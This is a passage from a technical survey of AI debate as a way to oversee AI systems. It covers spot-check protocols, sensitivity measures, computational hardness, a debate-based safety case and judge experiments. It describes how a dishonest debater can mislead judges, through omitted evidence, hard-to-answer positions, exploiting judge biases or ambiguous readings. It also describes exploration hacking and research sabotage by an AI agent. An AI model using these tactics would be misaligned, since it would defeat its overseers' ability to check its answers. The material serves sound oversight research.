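The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Let *z* be Alice's list of answers and *f* the agreed rule. A sensitive block is a set *B* of answers such that reversing all of them would change *f*(*z*). The sensitivity is the value of this linear program:

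maximise Σ *w*_B over all sensitive blocks *B*,

subject to *w*_B ≥ 0, and Σ *w*_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain sub-claim *i*, for every *i*.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem. The aim is to spread as much weight as possible over the blocks without loading any sub-claim with more than 1. A second program always has the same value:

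minimise Σ *t*ᵢ over all sub-claims *i*,

subject to *t*ᵢ ≥ 0, and Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*.

Bob uses this second program to weight the sub-claims so that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim about a statistical assumption, which stands if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of them for the majority to fail, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 satisfies the program. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support the claim, so a random pick finds one with probability at least 17/66,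 or about one in four. Ten independent picks would all miss at most about 5% of the time.

If she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is decisive, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob would have to check all of them to be sure of finding a single false report.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False reports needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that one pick catches a false majority |
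|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers to win with "yes" and at least 66 opposing papers to win with "no". If the true number of supporting papers is between 34 and 65, an honest Alice loses with either answer unless she finds a different split.

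Bob can calculate the sensitivity of a majority vote with a simple formula, but for an arbitrary rule, even deciding whether any sensitive block exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a simple rule that everybody accepts at the start.

### Three levels of spot checks

Suppose that a majority of 99 smaller claims settles the claim about each paper, and that 99 more settle each of those. Working through the whole tree would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgements. With *q* = 99, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the comparison is

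*q*ᵈ = 970,299 and ρᵈ = 64.

If Alice's top answer is false, a single debate exposes her with probability at least 1/64. Running 191 debates raises this to 95%, and each debate uses one human answer. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer in total, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. In this protocol, an honest Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 per debate, provided she can answer the upper ones directly. The number of debates still grows quickly with depth, and ten levels would give 4¹⁰, or about a million.

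The figure of 1/ρ per level comes from Bob's chance of picking a wrong sub-answer. If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, correcting all her wrong sub-answers would change her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on that block sum to at least 1, and all his weights together sum to at most ρ, so he picks one of the wrong sub-answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at the next level, which starts from that wrong sub-answer.

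This is also why honest play becomes a dominant strategy, meaning one that works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable split passes every check and agrees with the person at the end, regardless of which sub-claims Bob picks. An honest Bob computes his weights from the answers he sees, so he doesn't need to predict Alice's strategy. Secretly knowing where the error lies doesn't help Alice, because Bob's weights cover every set of errors that could matter. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the estimator's holds only on average.

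Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice only if a suitable split exists. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and the limit is 4. The claim is true, but Alice loses at once if she reports 50. If she reports 66 instead, 16 of her reports are false, and a single pick misses them about three times in four. Repeated debates would probably expose her, but a true claim would then be rejected.

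Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If Alice must win all 191 debates and the judge makes unpredictable errors 1% of the time, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least once. The overseer could count her losses instead, but would have to distinguish an honest Alice who loses 1% of debates from a dishonest one who may lose only 2.5%. Li and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the judge's answers are correct.

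### What no black-box protocol can improve

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the questions at the bottom are different. Any procedure that gets the verdict right with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the human answers turn out to be, needs at least

(1 − 2δ)ρᵈ

of those answers. For ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and 90% reliability, this is 52. The bound holds even if the judge can see the whole tree, choose each question in light of earlier answers, question Alice freely and get help from an honest Bob.

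The case of 50 supporting papers out of 99 shows why. Suppose all 50 support the claim in one world, but in another, the one the judge is least likely to check does not. A judge who checks ten papers has at most a 20% chance of checking that one. If the judge doesn't check it, the two worlds look the same, and questioning Alice can't distinguish them if she says the same thing in both.

This count includes answers that Bob looks up or predicts for himself, so doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the bound. Better cross-examination, extra rounds or different rewards cannot substantially reduce the count for the same tree, as long as human judgement can be accessed only by asking questions. A less sensitive split of the same claim could still require fewer answers.

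Known structure in the oracle's answers could also help. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a single-prover method that needs only one query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because the values of such a polynomial constrain one another. A database can be converted into this form, but Li and colleagues doubt that human judgement can, because the conversion would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgement.

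A protocol could also use what Bob knows. An experienced mathematician may see at once which of several lemmas is false. Beth Barnes, in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, hoped for a way to separate arguments whose flaws the debaters could quickly locate from those whose flaws they could not, a distinction that spot checks do not use.

### Which arguments are stable

Scientists who combine studies already check whether the result is stable by repeating the analysis with each study left out in turn. They become suspicious if one omission changes the result. The verdict on a piece of software can be stable in the same way if many of its tests overlap, since one unreliable test need not change it.

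The single-prover spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate* treat every answer alike, which requires a stricter kind of stability. *How to Avoid Debate* defends this requirement on the grounds that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right means little. For the claim that 66 of 99 papers agree, spreading the weight over all 99 papers gives 99/17, or about 5.8. Li and colleagues get 3.9 because Bob ignores the 33 papers that Alice doesn't rely on.

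Long proofs fail the test because all *n* steps must be true, which makes each step a sensitive block and the sensitivity *n*. Arranging the steps in a tree doesn't help. A thousand-step proof split into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten more has ρᵈ = 10³ = 1,000. The legal contract in which one misplaced comma could be disastrous has this structure, and so do many claims about safety, such as the claim that a program is free of back doors, which is true only if every part of the program is free of them.

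If a claim depends only on one identified document, its sensitivity is 1, because Bob knows where to look. The same claim fails the main-text definition in prover-estimator debate, which requires an error in the fact to shrink by half before it reaches the claim. Under the newer measure, an argument takes a lot of work to check when it has many places where a single error would overturn the claim.

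Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose making fragile arguments stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for every human judgement and taking a majority vote. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three independent pieces are each 90% reliable, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three come from the same dataset, the majority may be right no more than 90% of the time. The protocol does not test for independence, so the judge has to establish it by other means. The vote also makes the protocol's safety depend on independence, whereas without the vote, stability was needed only for usefulness.

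Voting doesn't make a long proof robust under the newer measure either. If three papers support each of a thousand steps, two false papers on the same step still invalidate the whole proof. The sensitivity rises from 1,000 to 1,500 because the measure depends on the worst set of errors, however unlikely that set is.

Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject sensitive arguments when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement. Even if people judge each step correctly 99.9% of the time and their errors are independent, they judge all of a thousand steps correctly only 37% of the time. The case for rejecting sensitive arguments is weaker when a computer can check the steps, or when the debaters would know at once if a step were wrong. Judges who reject them in those cases lose true conclusions and gain little protection against errors.

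Barnes regards this as the unsolved part of the obfuscated arguments problem, since a judge could always stay safe by rejecting both honest and obfuscated arguments. She does not think prover-estimator debate solves her original examples, though she concedes that the honest debaters in those experiments might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The answer matters because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, also assumes stability.

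### A paper left off the list

Alice can still mislead the judge by leaving some of the evidence out of the split. Suppose 66 of 150 relevant papers support her claim and 84 do not. She lists the 66 and 33 of the others, and truthfully says which are which. The claim then appears to have two-thirds support and a sensitivity of 3.9. Every paper Bob picks matches her description, so she wins every debate even though her claim is false.

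Li and colleagues exclude this case by definition. In their theorem, the agreed rule must give the right answer to the main claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right, and this must be easy for people to verify. The rule may reject splits that are correct but hard to verify. Someone therefore has to check the list before the spot checks begin. The protocol doesn't give this job to Bob, who can object only that a split is too sensitive.

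The protocol could require Alice to add a sub-claim that the list is complete. This would raise the sensitivity by only 1, to about 4.9, and Bob would pick the new sub-claim about one time in five. But the person would then have to decide whether a paper is missing. Breaking that question into smaller ones, such as whether each journal contains another relevant paper, produces a long series of claims that must all be true.

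Letting Bob object by naming an omitted paper would be easier, since a person can quickly check one example. This extra move should work for published research that both debaters can search. It would not help in cases like the bridge game, where only one side holds the missing evidence.

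## What worst-case hardness says about real debaters

With spot checks, Bob doesn't have to search for a flaw. In the strategic argumentation game, and in most debate protocols, a debater still has to find a legal move or a false step, and the hardness theorems describe only the hardest cases of that search. Dvořák and Dunne explain that theorists define an algorithm's running time on argument graphs of size *n* as its time on the graph with *n* arguments that takes it longest. A problem can therefore be NP-complete even if a program quickly solves nearly every graph that comes up in practice.

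### Easy positions and good enough moves

How hard it is to find a legal move depends partly on how many there are. Suppose one in a thousand subsets of a player's private arguments would restore the claim. Under the grounded rule the player can test each subset quickly, and 3,000 random tries will find a legal move about 95% of the time. If the player holds a hundred arguments and only one subset works, random tries will almost certainly fail, and the player needs a method that uses the structure of the graph.

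A graph that is easy for the judge can still be hard for the players. In Maher's PSPACE-completeness proof, for example, the graphs are cycle-free and a judge can compute the verdict on them in polynomial time.

A debater may not need a sure win, though. In the earlier example, Pr could prove *b* through *g* or through *c* but could not tell which route Op could block. If Pr thinks there is an 80% chance that Op can block the route through *c*, Pr can argue through *g* and expect to win 80% of the time. Pr needs a model of Op that is right more often than not, but no hard computation. The players that Governatori and colleagues study have no such model, but AI debaters that had played each other thousands of times might well develop one.

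Lechner and colleagues expect AI systems to get their advantage from this kind of learning. They argue that no physical computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When an AI system seems to solve them, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about which cases occur in the world.

### How solvers do on argument graphs

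Researchers test programs on argument graphs at the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). Wallner (2026) announced the final results of the latest edition, held in 2025, in *ICCMA 2025*. The main track used 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). A program had 20 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory for each question. Even the smallest graph has far too many sets of arguments to try one by one.

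A program's score is its average time in seconds, with every failure counted as 2,400 seconds. A score of 72.9 therefore means at most nine failures, because ten failures alone would bring the average to at least 74.5. A separate track gave 60 seconds per question to heuristic programs, which may give wrong answers.

| Question about an argument | Class | Best score | Most failures that score allows | Correct answers from the best heuristic program |
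|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in at least one stable set? | NP | 72.9 | 9 of 322 | 310 |
| Is it in every stable set? | coNP | 103.2 | 13 of 322 | 307 |
| Is it in every preferred set? | Π₂ᵖ | 127.2 | 17 of 322 | 306 |
| Is it in at least one semi-stable set? | Σ₂ᵖ | 136.6 | 18 of 322 | 303 |

ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives a best score of 99.0 for the task of producing a stable set, which means at most 13 failures. The heuristic results need more caution, because a program that only has to answer yes or no will sometimes be right by luck. The lowest-ranked program on the first question still got 152 right.

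One reason for these results is that many questions have shortcuts. For example, any argument that the grounded rule accepts also belongs to every preferred set, so a program can often answer the third question in the table by applying that much easier rule. Kuhlmann and Thimm (2023), in *A Discussion of Challenges in Benchmark Generation for Abstract Argumentation*, point out that this shortcut settles most of the "yes" cases in graphs from the 2017 competition. They built a generator, described in *The KWT Benchmark Generator for ICCMA 2025*, that blocks the shortcut by giving each argument that would otherwise be easy to accept at least one attacker, so that the grounded rule should accept nothing. It also adds a self-attacking argument to prevent stable sets, which would offer another shortcut. The 2025 competition included up to 30 of these graphs, yet the best program failed on at most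 17 graphs of any kind.

The competition also had a track of 320 cases for arguments built from assumptions and rules. Some cases came from a generator designed to produce hard ones, and others from a generator inspired by a real application. Apostolakis and colleagues describe the second group as computationally simple for the questions asked. This fits the idea that hard cases are more common when someone tries to make them, which matters for debate because a dishonest debater has a reason to try.

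No track covers the choice of which private arguments to reveal. In the closest one, the graph changes between questions, but the organisers choose the changes. Still, the first question in the table is in the same complexity class as finding a move under the grounded rule. The programs with the best scores in the table use SAT solvers, which are general programs for deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A debater could try the same method, with a variable for each private argument that records whether to reveal it. A program could therefore plausibly find legal moves often in positions with a hundred arguments, though the competition does not test this.

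The competition's programs also receive a finished graph. In a real debate, somebody first has to think of the arguments and work out which attack which. Dvořák and Dunne treat this as a separate computational problem.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A problem can take exponential time in the worst case even if programs solve common cases quickly. The usual reason to expect exponential time is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with *n* variables.

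Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. It also counts the assignments that satisfy the formula. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the exponent in the bound from OpenAI's independent proof as

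*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

This saving is tiny for any realistic *n*. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 97% of *n*. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm doesn't help a debater in practice.

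After the refutation, the hardness theorem no longer gives a standard reason to expect that choosing a move takes exponential time. The problem is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open, so there may be no polynomial-time method. Fortnow adds that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although they have lost this support. Maher's argument that cheating is harder than honest play is unaffected because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

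A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically speed up other NP-complete problems. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target, and the travelling salesman problem. Translating either into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm is slower than existing methods. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm than OpenAI's.

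The same issue arises in argument games. A formula can describe a position with *A* arguments, no cycles of attacks and at most three attackers per argument, using two variables for each argument. One represents whether the argument is on the table, and the other whether the grounded rule accepts it. The formula states that the rule accepts an argument exactly when the argument is on the table and the rule accepts none of its attackers. The number of variables is proportional to *A*, so the new algorithms can find a legal move in time subexponential in *A*.

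If the graph has cycles, the formula must also encode the order in which the grounded rule accepts arguments. A simple way to do this is to number the rounds, which takes about log *A* variables per argument, or about *A* log *A* in total. The exponent in OpenAI's bound then grows like *A* √log *A* log log *A*. Trying every set of arguments has an exponent of at most *A*, so with this translation the bound is no longer an improvement. A more compact translation might restore the gain.

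### Whether training finds the moves

An AI debater would normally learn to argue by playing many debates, not by running a SAT algorithm, so the practical issue is whether training leads to good moves.

Chen and colleagues, whose work Lechner and colleagues summarise, model debate as a game that the same two players repeat with fixed payoffs. There are too many possible arguments to list, so each debater relies on an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that searches them. With it, the debaters can efficiently follow strategies whose average play approaches an equilibrium. However, if the arguments were moves in the strategic argumentation game, the subroutine might have to solve an NP-complete problem. The result would then show how to turn good replies into good long-run play, but not how to find those replies. It also assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct.

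Lechner and colleagues instead study debaters who must learn what convinces the judge. One of their examples shows how much the training objective matters. A Proposer and a Responder debate the same yes-or-no question many times. The Proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, without knowing which is strong. If the argument is strong, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says. If it is weak, the judge adopts the Responder's answer.

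Suppose the Responder tries to minimise its losses in the worst case. A Proposer with the right answer and the strong argument beats every Responder in every round, so all of the Responder's strategies have the same worst case. Always agreeing with the Proposer is therefore optimal by this standard. The Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, and the Responder always agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer and the Proposer has no reason to change it.

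The outcome is better if the Responder minimises regret, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. Its best strategy is then to always object, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the right answer.

In another constructed example, competing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But in this theory, cooperating debaters already share the goal of giving correct answers, and overseers use debate because they can't assume that AIs have that goal.

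The theory also counts mistakes rather than computing time. Its best learner compares every possible debate against every judge that fits the evidence so far, which could be infeasible even if the learner makes few mistakes. The theory therefore does not show whether a learner with limited computing power would find the moves.

### A safety case that assumes good play

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where this gap would matter to a developer. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

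1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which both debaters play close to their best strategies.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. The agent works in an offline data centre that its operators reset after each job, so a few bad answers should do limited harm. The relevant measure is then the error rate on the questions the agent actually gets, and rare hard cases matter less than they would if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

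Computational hardness threatens the first claim, because training may stop improving before the debaters find their best moves. The sketch focuses on a different obstacle, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know the argument. This is withholding on a larger scale, since a debater that keeps an argument out of training never learns to use it.

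The sketch therefore requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, but according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. One proposal is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the debaters had not been passing up large rewards. But her reward would also stay high if she were using obfuscated arguments. The sketch rules out such arguments with a separate assumption about the protocol.

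*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases, unlike those in established industries, rarely pay enough attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly answers this objection by covering both training and deployment, but the first claim still needs evidence about how well real debaters search.

### Which side the hardness protects

Computational hardness may protect the honest debater. A dishonest debater must find true arguments that together mislead the judge and survive any reply, while the honest debater may only have to say what it knows. Obfuscated arguments suggest the opposite, because the honest debater then has the harder task of answering them.

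NP-completeness doesn't determine which side benefits, because two problems in the same class can require very different amounts of work in a particular debate. For example, suppose both debaters have the same computing budget, the honest debater has all the information it needs to reply to a misleading argument, and the judge rules correctly once both the argument and the reply have been presented. Suppose also that the misleading argument takes 1,000 units of computation to find and the reply takes a million.

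| Each debater's budget | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 | Neither debater finds its argument, and the honest side is safe. |
| 10,000 | The dishonest debater misleads the judge, and the honest debater has no reply. |
| 2,000,000 | Both debaters find their arguments, and the honest side wins. |

More capable debaters could therefore make a debate less reliable before they make it more reliable. If the two amounts of computation required were reversed, the honest side would be safe no matter how much computation the debaters had.

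The dishonest debater can also steer the debate towards topics where replies are hard to find. To do this, it needs a method that takes little computation and produces positions that are reliably hard for its opponent. NP-completeness implies only that some hard cases exist if P differs from NP, so it doesn't guarantee that such a method exists. Multiplying two large primes, as in the earlier debates about factors, is a plausible method. Whether there is an equally dependable method for ordinary arguments about science or policy is an empirical question.

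An experimenter could investigate why honest debaters lose by replaying debates they lost. If giving the honest debater more computing time turns many losses into wins, good replies existed but took too much computation to find. If extra time doesn't help but access to the opponent's documents does, the honest debater lost because the opponent withheld information. If neither helps, finding a good reply may still take too much computation, or the judge may have failed to recognise one.

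## Experiments with human and AI judges

Several research teams have read debates that the honest side lost and recorded what went wrong. When the judge could read only the passages that debaters quoted from a hidden text, honest debaters lost mostly because they chose poor quotations. When there was no hidden text, the judge often heard the right point but failed to use it.

Most of these experiments assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, so the judge's accuracy equals the share of debates the honest side wins. Researchers usually compare this accuracy with accuracy under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

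### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual arrangement, in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations, so they can't invent evidence, but they choose what the judge sees. Among debates in ordinary language, these are the closest to the formal games in which players choose what to reveal.

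In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with skilled human debaters and judges who could decide when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

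*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn the model wrote 16 candidate arguments and submitted the one that scored best for persuasiveness. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the true side more than the false one.

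Khan and colleagues point out that if an adviser shows no contrary evidence, the judge can hardly tell whether the story contains none or the adviser is hiding some. An opponent who has read the same story can quote what the adviser left out.

But the opponent has to find the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts were most often caused by the correct debater choosing poor quotations. This came up about two and a half times as often as the next most common cause, failing to answer the other side's arguments. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the judges' own lapses were more prominent. The most frequent was missing a clear argument from the honest debater, followed by trusting a false intuition and ending the debate after one round. Under consultancy, the most frequent problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

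Both debaters here had the whole text, unlike in the bridge game, where only the opponent held the decisive record. The honest debater could therefore have quoted anything the other side omitted, so the dishonest debater's omissions did harm only when the honest debater also overlooked the passage or judged it unimportant. A capable model can search a story of a few thousand words, so these mistakes probably reflect poor judgement about what would convince the judge more than a shortage of computing power.

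### When the judge can see the whole problem

It is unclear how much of the benefit in these experiments comes from argument and how much from giving the judge pieces of the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by adding tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked the story. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and a judge who read a debate sometimes did no better than one who answered alone.

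They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve came from a set of logic exercises, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve came from a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Poor debating by the honest side accounted for three of the 24 failures.

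More computing power for the honest debater would not have prevented most of these errors. In the logic exercises, the honest debater had usually found the reply already.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this kind of failure more closely in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge saw the full problem and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote and defended the answer. A second copy, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

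Nobody in this format has to defend a claim they believe is false, and the debaters may agree, so the study has no single figure for how often the honest side won. Plain accuracy would also mislead. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, they calculated

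F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

and then averaged the two. For incorrect answers, *TP* counts those the judge rejected, *FP* counts correct answers the judge rejected, and *FN* counts incorrect answers the judge accepted. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
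|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it.

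Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the pairings where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairings worked through the problem themselves at least 78% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise summarised the disagreement without testing it.

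With only five pairings, other explanations are possible. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds a mathematics task and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The table doesn't show whether this is right, since a judge that solves 12.5% of very hard puzzles may well be more capable than one that solves 59% of easier programming problems.

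Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. This is convenient for an overseer who wants short debates, but it limits what we can learn about strategic argument from the experiment. In the formal games, what a player reveals now matters because of what the opponent can reveal later, but in this experiment the later turns hardly mattered.

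### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's existing beliefs can also decide a debate. Carro and colleagues collected judgements from 507 people on ten subjects in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended a true and a false statement, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no document that the judges lacked.

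The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% reflects an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate group's low starting point makes its improvement look stronger than it is. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41% to about 50%. The honest side lost about two debates in five, and at least 53 of 92 coin-tossers would be right about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that they ended up better than chance.

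People who were very confident in their answers were right more often. Of everyone who read a debate and answered individually, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right. Among the 28% who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were right.

The AI judges mostly knew the answers already:

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
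| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The study shows that people had more to learn from the debates, not that they make better judges on these questions, since every AI judge except Gemma finished well ahead of them. A judge who already knows the right answer has little to gain from hearing a debate and could be talked out of that answer.

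Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to adopt true or false general beliefs. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy under the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These judges may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so the results are only a rough guide to how a mistaken AI judge would behave.

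An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), reported more encouraging results. People judged controversial claims 10% more accurately overall after a debate than after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, ordinary AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges given human-like personas 78.5%. In both studies debate helped people with false beliefs, but an honest debater may still fail to persuade them.

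### Systematic errors and juries

A judge's predictable mistakes are especially dangerous because a debater can steer the debate towards them, as Bob did when arguing over a logical formula. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) identifies systematic human error as a weak point in both its own safety case sketch for debate and Anthropic's research agenda.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in debates that break a question into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also warn that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve the error, no matter how many members it has.

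A jury of judges helps only if its members differ enough that few claims mislead a majority. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right about a claim, independently of the others. A majority vote of three judges is then right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 71.0% of the time. But if the dishonest debater finds a claim that misleads 60% of judges, a vote of seven is wrong 71.0% of the time. Adding judges therefore makes the outcome worse if the debater can choose claims that most of them get wrong.

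Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of AI models. Under majority vote, the accuracy of human juries rose from 43.1% before they read a debate to 62.5% after. When confident answers were given more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the jurors did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Some judges on the AI juries were instructed to hold false beliefs, and otherwise identical panels differed by one such judge. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting, and seven did not do significantly better than three. Forcing three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without forced agreement, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the correct answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Among these copies, the majority tended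 to win whether or not it was right.

Discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges on seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members came from different model families, and lowered it slightly when all seven were copies of one model. Carro and colleagues had also given the mixed panels different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models.

Juries can correct errors of judgement, but even perfectly diverse jurors all read the same transcript, so they can't supply evidence that neither debater presented. In the bridge game, no juror would see the records office's confirmation, so jurors who applied the grounded rule would all keep the bridge shut.

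### What debaters learn when they train to win

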